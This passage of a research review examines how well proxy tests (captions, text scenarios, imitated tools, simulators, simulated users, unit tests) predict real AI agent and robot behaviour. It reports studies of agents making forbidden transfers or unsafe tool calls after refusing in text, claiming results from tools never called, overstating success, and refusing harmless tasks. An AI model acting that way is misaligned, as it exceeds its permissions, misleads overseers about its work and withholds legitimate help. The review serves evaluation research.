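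Ahmed and colleagues then repeated the grading with the images themselves. Over 12,000 answers, the judge reached the same verdict as it had with the captions 97.9 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.951. In a smaller run of 1,500 answers, the figures were 98.0 percent and 0.960. The measured effect of training was also similar, with the error rate falling by 39.3 percentage points when the judge used captions and 38.8 when it used images. Captions tracked this change far better than text tracked the Qwen upgrades.

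The judge only had to decide whether an answer fitted the image. A caption that mentions a street sign is enough to rule out an answer that describes a colon. Agreement was lowest, at 95.5 percent, when the wrong image came from the same field as the right one. If one chest X-ray replaces another, for example, a twelve-word caption may not distinguish them. The judge was also classifying another model's answer, so the test did not depend on how seeing an image would affect the judge's own choices.

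The two runs agreed closely, but the same judge produced both, so its verdicts could still be wrong. Its kappa against human labels was only 0.628, mainly because it counted too many answers as errors. A judge that saw the images instead of captions would have made most of the same mistakes.

A judge model that gets neither the image nor a caption has to infer what the user was asking about. Noe and colleagues tested two judge models this way, and the models' safety ratings usually agreed with human ratings slightly less than when the models had the image.

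### When a caption is enough

A caption can replace an image when it contains every fact the task depends on and the team isn't trying to test whether the model can recognise those facts in an image. Grading often meets both conditions, and so does testing what a model knows. For example, the robot team can use written scenes to test whether its model understands that a toddler beside a hot stove needs help.

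Those written scenes can't show how often the model will notice the toddler, and they are weak evidence of what it will do once it has. The models Yang and colleagues tested made different choices when shown pictures instead of captions, even though they could read the dilemma and had written the captions themselves. The team testing the model can't apply a standard correction, because images made some models more reckless and others more cautious.

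To judge a new safety prompt, the team should test the old and new prompts on a sample of real photographs as well as on the written scenes, and compare the effect of changing the prompt in each case. This can reveal a prompt that helps only when someone has already described the danger in words. Photographs are still an imperfect test, since a moving robot sees more than a still image shows, and simulators of physical scenes have weaknesses of their own.

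## Do a model's stated choices and simulated tool calls predict what it does with real tools?

To delete a file or send money, a language model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a command and the values to use. A program around the model runs the command and returns the result. Developers call a model with tools an *agent*. Because live tests are risky, developers mostly use tests that stop short of the real action. Suppose a company wants to know whether its agent would delete customer records without approval. It could use any of the tests below, which are ordered from least to most like the real action.

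| Test | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Question | Asks the model whether it would delete records without approval |
| Text-only scenario | Describes a full disk and an impatient manager, and asks the model what it would do next |
| Imitated tool | Gives the model a delete command, and has another model write the replies |
| Sandbox | Runs the model's commands on a copy of the database |
| Live system | Connects the model to the real database |

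In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 benchmarks by how realistic their environments are. Thirty-four use sandboxes, often with made-up tools. Four run real software in containers (sealed-off computer environments), one has a language model imitate the tools, and only one uses live systems.

### Stated and revealed preferences

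Economists distinguish between *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, and *revealed preferences*, which are what their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the two in language models in *Alignment Revisited*. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten wordings. They then gave the models concrete scenarios and compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it chose accordingly. The average gap was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

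Part of that gap comes from differences between the questions and from chance, rather than from inconsistency. One general question asks whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model is told that it is Peter and has to choose between Veronica and Flora. A model can answer that most people care more about looks and still pick the richer woman for Peter without contradicting itself. Chance also inflates the figure because the measure ignores the direction of each gap. A model that answered ten general questions and ten scenarios at random would show an average gap of about 18 points.

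*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares one-shot questions designed to measure preferences with strategic games. Models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in the one-shot questions. Both studies used only text, so they can't show what the models would do with tools, but the models' answers changed even with the small shift from a direct question to a more involved task.

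### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models choose repeatedly between two outcomes of the same kind, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving some number of another animal. They used these choices to give each outcome a score, its *utility*, so that a larger difference between two scores meant the model was more likely to choose the higher-scoring outcome. The scores correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that were not used to calculate them.

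Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for the outcomes they preferred. They asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, one promising an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing the promises.

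Across 8,400 such pairs, the version with the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, excluding ties (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit, and the version with the preferred outcome didn't win more often when the difference in utility was larger.

The judges could recognise better work. They preferred the piece written with a plea in the prompt about how important the competition was 76.8 percent of the time, and the piece written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" 61.2 percent of the time. The models could therefore have written better pieces, but the promised outcomes didn't lead them to.

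The 94.4 percent figure shows only that the models' choices predict more choices of the same kind. The clarity ratings of Upworthy headlines had the same weakness, since they were precise but barely predicted clicks.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it measured only writing quality, and a model may give little weight to a promise from an invented sponsor. The outcome did matter when the sponsor would fund something harmful, as the models' work then beat work from a prompt with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) also found that stated preferences predicted which donations five leading models recommended and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance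 were mixed. Stated preferences may therefore predict a model's advice fairly well but its effort poorly.

### A bank transfer limit

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two models with and without tools in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They told both models that no bank transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a larger payment into smaller ones was also forbidden. Each model then received 250 requests in each of three conditions: without tools, with a simulated bank that let forbidden transfers through, and with a simulated bank that blocked them. Some of the 1,500 runs used plain requests, and others added a complication, such as describing the transfer as an internal adjustment. The table shows how often the models broke the rules.

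| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B with tools | Mistral 7B with tools | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | None reported |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 76% | None reported |
| Needs arithmetic | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claims authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues describe this as a rise from 0 percent without tools to as much as 85 percent with them. But the 0 percent was certain in advance, because a model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer. It is more useful to compare what the models wrote with what they did. That difference is still large for Llama, since none of its text replies broke the rules.

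Mistral's results are less clear. The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but up to 18 percent of Mistral's text replies broke the rules. For emergency requests, Mistral broke the rules 18 percent of the time with or without tools, so the text test exactly predicted the rate with tools.

Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking forbidden transfers hides how often a model attempts them. On the arithmetic requests, they report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers 82 percent of the time but completed them only 41 percent of the time. Blocking can't explain the gap, because they measured completed transfers in the bank that blocked nothing. Perhaps Llama broke the rules in 41 of 50 runs with each bank, and they divided the completed transfers by all 100 runs. If so, the true completion rate in the bank that blocked nothing was 82 percent, the same as the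 attempt rate.

The study covers one kind of task and two older models, released in 2023 and 2024. It also lacks a condition in which the model is told that no program will run the transfer command it writes. Such a condition would help show whether a model's behaviour changes because it can act or because it is writing a command instead of a sentence.

### Refusing in text and then calling the tool

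Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Behavior Beyond Text*, using matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests as ordinary chat and again with tools available. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected patient data. The last column of the table below is derived from the other three.

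| Model | Refused in text | Unsafe calls, all requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in text | Unsafe calls, requests not refused in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

A model's refusal in chat did help predict whether it would make an unsafe call on the same request. Llama was half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused in chat as on one it hadn't. The difference was much smaller for Qwen.

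Refusal rates didn't help in choosing between the models, since the rank correlation between refusing in text and avoiding unsafe calls was −0.1. Five models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but a company that chose Qwen over Gemma for its higher refusal rate would have got three times as many unsafe calls. A low rate of unsafe calls can also be misleading. Command R called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40 percent of harmless requests, so its low rate of unsafe calls is partly due to how rarely it uses tools at all.

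The requests with tools named particular tools, while the chat versions didn't mention any, so the wording may explain some of the difference. An internal signal associated with refusing was also weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

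A small pilot in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests in text sometimes reduces its harmful tool calls too. The researchers trained several models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three cases, harmful calls fell and harmless ones continued as before. But Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools even for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B began to produce repeated fragments of tool calls. A text-only test would have missed these failures. Each result comes from a single training run, so the pilot can't show how often such training works.

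A test that gives a model tools can still miss forbidden actions if the tester reads only the model's final message. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools. All six sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused the request in their final message. This happened 219 times even in runs where the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised. In a third of the study's runs, though, software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model, so a refusal in those runs may only be the model reporting the block.

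The opposite mismatch also occurs, with agents sometimes reporting results from tools they never called. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 33,583 records from 13 agents and found this in 0 to 42.5 percent of records, depending on the model. It happened largely because the test software let a model write its call and its final answer in one go. On the same 306 records, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 percent when a program searched its answers for expected text, but 5.6 percent when a program checked its calls and their results.

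### Tools that a language model imitates

Building a working copy of every tool takes a lot of effort. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses GPT-4 to simulate the tools instead. When the agent writes a call, such as a request to send an email, GPT-4 generates a plausible reply and the agent continues. A language model then judges whether the agent did anything dangerous. According to Li and colleagues, ToolEmu covered 311 tools, and a test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours to build and use a real sandbox.

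Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu flagged were realistic. Li and colleagues call the remaining 31.2 percent a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs that a test wrongly flags. The 68.8 percent does not measure how much dangerous behaviour ToolEmu missed.

Newer models still struggle to imitate tools accurately. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exact contents of a system, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and how the contents would change. The models were right at least 99 percent of the time when nothing should change, but when the contents should change, they predicted the new contents correctly in only 10 to 23 percent of cases.

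The simulated replies were often right even when the stored data was wrong. For calls that changed data, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right reply 76 percent of the time but updated the data correctly only 23 percent of the time. A simulated bank might confirm a transfer without reducing the balance, and the agent could then make a second transfer that a real bank would refuse.

The scoring was strict, since a single wrong timestamp counted as a failure and some timestamps were impossible to predict. But the models also had an advantage, because they were given the current contents, which most imitators have to work out from the conversation so far.

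These errors may matter less for some purposes. *Gecko* (2026) reports the closest thing to a paired comparison. A judge model assessed the same task solutions twice, once run with real tools and once with imitated ones. It correctly identified 96.7 percent of successful solutions with real tools and 91.3 percent with imitated ones, and 87.5 percent of failures with both. So imitation made agents look slightly less capable. The comparison doesn't cover unsafe behaviour, and because it kept the solutions fixed, it can't show whether agents would have acted differently after seeing an imitated reply.

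Developers can also write ordinary code that imitates a tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares such code with records of real personal apps. The code's replies were about three times as similar to the real ones as a simpler imitation's were. The simpler imitation tended to return generic error messages where the real app would give a specific one, and an agent that receives a generic error may not learn what it did wrong.

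### Which step costs the most?

On matched requests, the largest measured drop in predictive power is between text and tool calls. Later steps towards real tool use may reduce it as much, but there is too little evidence to tell. Li and colleagues observe that more realistic benchmarks tend to report more unsafe behaviour. In ToolEmu, which simulates its tools, the safest agent failed 23.9 percent of the time, while OpenAgentSafety, which uses real software in containers, found unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86 percent of its risky tasks. The two benchmarks tested different agents on different tasks, so comparing these rates doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

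Li and colleagues also ran twelve models through four benchmarks, none of which used a live system, and found no sign that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. The benchmarks cover different dangers, from harmful requests to malicious instructions hidden in documents, which could explain the disagreement.

Testing tool calls instead of text takes little extra work. Gupta and colleagues recorded tool calls without running them and still found unsafe behaviour that the chat test had missed. The company with the customer database could likewise give its agent a delete command and log whether the agent calls it, without running the command. This works only for the agent's first call, because its next action depends on the reply. For longer tasks, the company should use a working copy of the database, which will track deletions far more reliably than a language model simulating it can.

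## Do simulated environments predict results in real ones?

Simulated environments include working copies of databases and virtual kitchens in which robots pick up cups. Robotics researchers often check whether results in simulation match results on real hardware. Real trials are slow because someone has to supervise the robot and put every object back afterwards. But a dropped object does little harm, so researchers can use *paired evaluation*, which means measuring the same systems on the same cases with both the proxy and the target.

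In robotics, a *policy* is a program that receives camera images and an instruction, such as to put a banana in a box, and controls the robot's arm. Developers mainly use a simulator to choose between policies, so they care most about whether it ranks them correctly.

Some parts of robotics still lack evidence on whether simulated results predict real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for the physical world, finds that most results for agents that write code to control robots come from simulation alone.

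### Mean maximum rank violation

Rank correlation depends only on positions, so swapping two almost equal policies costs a simulator as much as swapping a good one with a bad one. Researchers therefore also report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which weights each mistake by how much it matters on the real robot. For each policy *i*, they look at every policy *j* that the simulator wrongly places above or below it, and take the largest gap between the two policies' real success rates, *R*. They then average over all *N* policies:

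MMRV = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> *v*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *v*<sub>ij</sub> is |*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>| if policies *i* and *j* rank in a different order in the simulator than on the robot, and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, each simulator puts one pair of policies in the wrong order.

| Policy | Success on the real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
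| A | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Simulator 1 swaps A and B, whose real success rates differ by 10 points. The largest violation is 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.20/3, or about 0.07. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which differ by 30 points, so its MMRV is 0.60/3, or 0.20. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

MMRV can also be low because the policies are about equally good. If three policies succeed 50, 52 and 54 percent of the time in the real environment, a simulator that completely reverses their order still has an MMRV of only 0.03.

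### Three simulators and a real robot

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators with the same real robot. The researchers tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, such as moving objects and opening and closing things. They changed the scenes in four ways and ranked the policies under each change, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The table shows the rank correlation between each simulator and the robot.

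| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as lighting or blur | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Positions of objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | Not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| Average MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's developers had reported a strong correlation with real robots, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, but here it had the lowest average of the three. A simulator validated on one set of policies and tasks may not work for a new set, just as a surrogate endpoint that works for one kind of drug may fail for another.

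REALM looks best, but five policies can't prove much. There are 120 ways to order them, and with five policies the formula for rank correlation reduces to 1 − Σ*d*²/20. To reach 0.7, Σ*d*² must be 6 or less. These are the orders that qualify:

| Difference from the real order | Σ*d*² | Rank correlation | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| One pair of neighbours swapped | 2 | 0.9 | 4 |
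| Two separate pairs of neighbours swapped | 4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| One policy moved two places | 6 | 0.7 | 6 |

Of the 120 possible orders, 14 reach 0.7, so a simulator that ranked the policies at random would reach it about 12 percent of the time. If three simulators each produced one random ranking, the chance that at least one would reach 0.7 is 31 percent.

REALM's 0.7 is an average over four rankings, but it is much weaker evidence than four independent rankings would give. Three of the simulated rankings were identical, and the fourth swapped only two adjacent policies, so the study effectively compares little more than one simulated ranking with four real ones.

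The real rankings are uncertain too. Each policy had only about 45 real runs under each change, so two equally good policies could easily differ by 10 points by chance. REALM's mistakes mostly involved policies whose measured success rates were less than 10 points apart, and some of them may be errors in the real results. The four real rankings had an average correlation of only 0.65 with one another, partly because of this noise and partly because the changes affect policies differently.

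*RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight robot control policies in a simulator that generates video of what the robot would see next, and compared the results with a real-world leaderboard. The reported correlation was 0.989. If the eight policies are unrelated, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.94 to 1.00, and testing more policies would help narrow it. The evaluation took 100 hours on a high-end chip. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated results for picking up objects and results from 752 real trials, though the evidence for opening and closing things was weaker.

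Mixing easy and hard tasks can also inflate a correlation, much as mixing prompt edits with model upgrades does. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training robots from videos of people, on four tasks, and reports a correlation of 0.89 between simulated and real success across all 16 combinations. But the tasks differed widely in difficulty. In simulation, the four methods put a mug on a plate 65 percent of the time on average, and a toy donut on a peg only 13 percent of the time. Any simulator that made the peg task harder than the plate task would show some of this correlation, even if it ranked the four methods poorly.

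### Do policies fail for the same reasons?

Developers also use simulators to decide what to fix. *A Practical Recipe* tested whether the three simulators could guide these decisions by scoring how much each change hurt each policy, from 0 (least harmful) to 1 (most harmful). These are the averages across the five policies.

| What changed | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
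| Wording of the instruction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Positions of objects | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

REALM ranks the four changes correctly. A team relying on VLA-Arena would have worked on object positions first, although unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble on the real robot. SIMPLER couldn't have revealed that problem because it has no test with unfamiliar objects.

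The researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail in the same ways they fail in reality, because the simulators that ranked policies better also reproduced their weaknesses better. There were only three simulators, so that pattern could easily be a coincidence. The advice is still sound, because a simulator can rank policies correctly for the wrong reasons, and it may then rank them incorrectly when a new policy has different weaknesses.

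They also fine-tuned each policy, training it briefly on examples from REALM so that unfamiliarity with the simulator wouldn't hide what the policy could do. The average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the MMRV halved to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator reproduced the policies' real weaknesses less well than with no fine-tuning, perhaps because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks. A team would need real trials to find out how much fine-tuning to do.

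### The right order at the wrong level

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) built a simulated copy of a robot's workspace from a short video and compared three policies on two tasks, putting a block in a bowl and packing fruit. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, with an MMRV of 0. But simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones in five of the six comparisons, and equal in the sixth.

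Each success rate came from 15 trials, so one trial changes the rate by almost 7 points, and most of these gaps are only one or two trials. Still, chance would rarely push five results in the same direction. Other simulators show a similar pattern. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that a video simulator based on Google's Veo model had a correlation of 0.86 with the real robot for its strongest policy but underestimated success. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports a bias in its success rates, and recommends trusting the simulator when one policy is substantially better than another.

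If the simulator in *DREAM* understates success by 0 to 14 points, a team can use it to drop weak policies but not to choose between close ones. A policy that leads by 30 points in simulation is almost certainly better in reality, but one that leads by 10 could be anywhere from 4 points worse to 24 points better.

The team also can't use the simulator to estimate how often the robot will succeed in a customer's kitchen. If the simulator is pessimistic, meaning it underestimates real success rates, the team might be able to use it as a one-sided check. If the customer requires 80 percent success and the policy succeeds 85 percent of the time in simulation, it will probably do at least as well on the real robot. This works only while the simulator stays pessimistic, so the team has to keep running some real trials to check.

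### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

In software, the best paired evidence is about the grader rather than the environment. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified give a model a real problem from an open-source project and run automated tests on the code it writes. On a real project, a *maintainer*, someone responsible for the code, reads a proposed change and decides whether to merge it.

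METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automated tests with human review. For its *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would have needed about 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The human developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average, so code that failed review could still have saved time.

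The second study was larger and used real maintainers. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, which came from five models and covered 95 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would therefore score 50 percent.

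On this adjusted scale, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that about 58 percent of the models' solutions passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged about 23 percent. The 68 percent baseline is uncertain because it comes from so few changes, but any baseline from 54 to 80 percent would still give an adjusted gap of about 16 to 29 points.

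The tests also produced a different ranking of the models than the maintainers did. METR estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
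| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last, mainly because maintainers objected to the quality of its code. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.46. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable because most tasks are similar in length, so the exact ranking based on maintainers' reviews could easily change. The large difference between the two columns is much more reliable.

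*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reply to METR, uses METR's data to argue that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. The data can't support that conclusion, because METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also now more than a year old.

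The comparison may be unfair to the models because each had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. But the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. METR suggests the gap may partly explain why AI tools slowed developers down in an experiment in early 2025.

Automated tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

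Newer models pass nearly all of these tests. Vals AI reports that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each pass at least 90 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks at every level of difficulty, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models. Scores are much lower on Senior SWE-Bench, which also grades code quality. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that the same two models and Claude Fable 5 each scored 34.7 percent. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap in scores doesn't show how much of the newer models' test-passing code a maintainer would reject.

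The three models that tied on Senior SWE-Bench also differ in which tasks they solved. Each solved 33, but only 13 of those were common to all three, and between them they solved 55 different tasks. A company choosing between them should try all three on its own code.

### Do web agents do worse on live sites?

Web agents carry out tasks in a browser, such as booking an appointment. Early tests often used saved web pages. Mind2Web, for example, used pages from 137 websites and checked each of an agent's actions against what a person had done. Saved pages don't respond to an agent's actions, so the agent can't recover from a mistake or find another way to finish the task.

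Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites and had people judge the results. The agents scored far lower than their published results on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager. Most of the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

WebVoyager also uses live websites, so the drop doesn't show how much difference a live site makes. It shows that success on WebVoyager's 15 sites, as judged by a language model, was a poor guide to success on many sites, as judged by people. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later tested agents on the same 300 tasks. The best result, 42.3 percent, came from SeeAct, an older design that did well once it ran on a better model, GPT-5.

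In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on filling in forms, making purchases and applying for jobs on 144 live sites. For safety, they blocked the final request that would have placed the order or sent the application. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3 percent of the 153 tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the results, which could have biased them in its favour, but human reviewers gave similar figures of 34.6 and 8.5 percent.

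Both models had scored much higher on benchmarks that use simulated sites or computers. Those benchmarks contain different tasks, so the use of live sites may explain only part of the difference in scores. But some of the failures seem specific to live sites. Many sites blocked the agents as bots, partly because they didn't type or move the mouse the way people do. Agents also refused some harmless tasks on safety grounds or stopped before the last step, which could happen on a simulated site too.

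Live tests have their own weaknesses. Sites change, and *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12 percent of a sample of Mind2Web tasks stopped working within a year. Live tests may also need a judge, and *WebForge* cites a study in which GPT-4o agreed with people only 68 percent of the time when judging web agents. A simulated site can record exactly what happened, so it doesn't need a judge. *WebPageBench* (2026) used such records to show that agents report success much more often than they achieve it.

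A changing site also makes it hard to compare two agents fairly, since one may face an easier version than the other. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that researchers need both controlled and live tests.

### What the two fields leave out

Robotics researchers run the same policy on the same task in simulated and real environments, so they can measure how much the environment matters. But they mostly record whether the robot finished the task, and rarely what else it did, such as knocking over a glass. The household robot team needs to know about these accidents. Even if a robot has none in 15 trials, its true accident rate could be as high as 18 percent.

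In METR's studies, tests and maintainers judge the same code, which isolates the effect of the grader. The studies don't show whether the code causes problems after it is merged that both the tests and the maintainer missed. The studies of web agents use real environments but don't run the same tasks in simulated ones, so they can't separate the difficulty of a live site from the difficulty of the task.

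Web researchers could borrow the method from robotics. They could build a working copy of a booking site, give the same agents the same tasks on the copy and the live site, and block the final request on the live one, as Zhang and colleagues did. Even a few dozen paired tasks would show whether agents succeed more often on the copy. Paired trials also let researchers combine simulated and real results statistically.

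## Can tests without people predict what happens with people?

Even an exact copy of a booking site has no person who wants to book something. Developers often fill that role with a *simulated user*, a language model told to play a customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated user has a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the agent has tools and company rules to follow. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

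### Simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding up to 77.8 percent of the time, and worse with four models that developers had trained to imitate users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to those four models' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

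Simulated customers also talk differently from real ones. In the air purifier task, a person gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for details, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29 percent of people's messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated users tended to suggest another approach.

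Zhou and colleagues argue that these habits make the test too easy, because simulated customers push back less and volunteer information the agent should have to ask for. But results from *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) suggest that volunteered information saves a strong agent some work without helping it succeed. Jain and Sandhu ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the simulated user. Across seven simulated users, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. In conversations with this fault, the agent's success rate was only about 4 points lower on average, and it made about one fewer tool call when it succeeded.

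A more likely reason is that people misread their instructions or follow only some of them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62 percent of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40 percent of those with simulated users. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would spend too much time fixing the agent's mistakes and too little helping it handle confused customers.

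### Which people does a simulated user resemble?

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To cover a range of difficulty, they ran every task five times with a simulated user and picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The simulated success rate on the chosen tasks was 50 percent by design.

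| Participants | Success with these people | Difference from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | +0.6 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | −10.6 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | −3.8 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | −6.5 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | −6.3 points |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1 percent against 33.4, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. The simulated result was about right for one group and 11 points too high for another, so, as with models that predict readers' clicks, no single correction would fix it.

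Even a correct average can hide errors that cancel out. The agent succeeded with Americans 31 percent of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and only 39 percent of the time on tasks it had completed three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the simulated users were perfect, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty. If every success rate were equally likely beforehand, we would expect a task that failed all five runs to succeed in about 14 percent of new runs. Chance explains much less of the fall on the moderate tasks, since we would expect a task with three successes to drop only from 60 to 57 percent. But each difficulty level had only three tasks, so one odd task could have shifted the result a lot.

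### Does a more human-sounding simulator predict better?

Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person can make it worse at predicting results with real people. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play the user on 50 tasks and asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, as people do. But on tasks of similar difficulty, the average gap between success rates with simulated and real customers grew from 18 points to 29.

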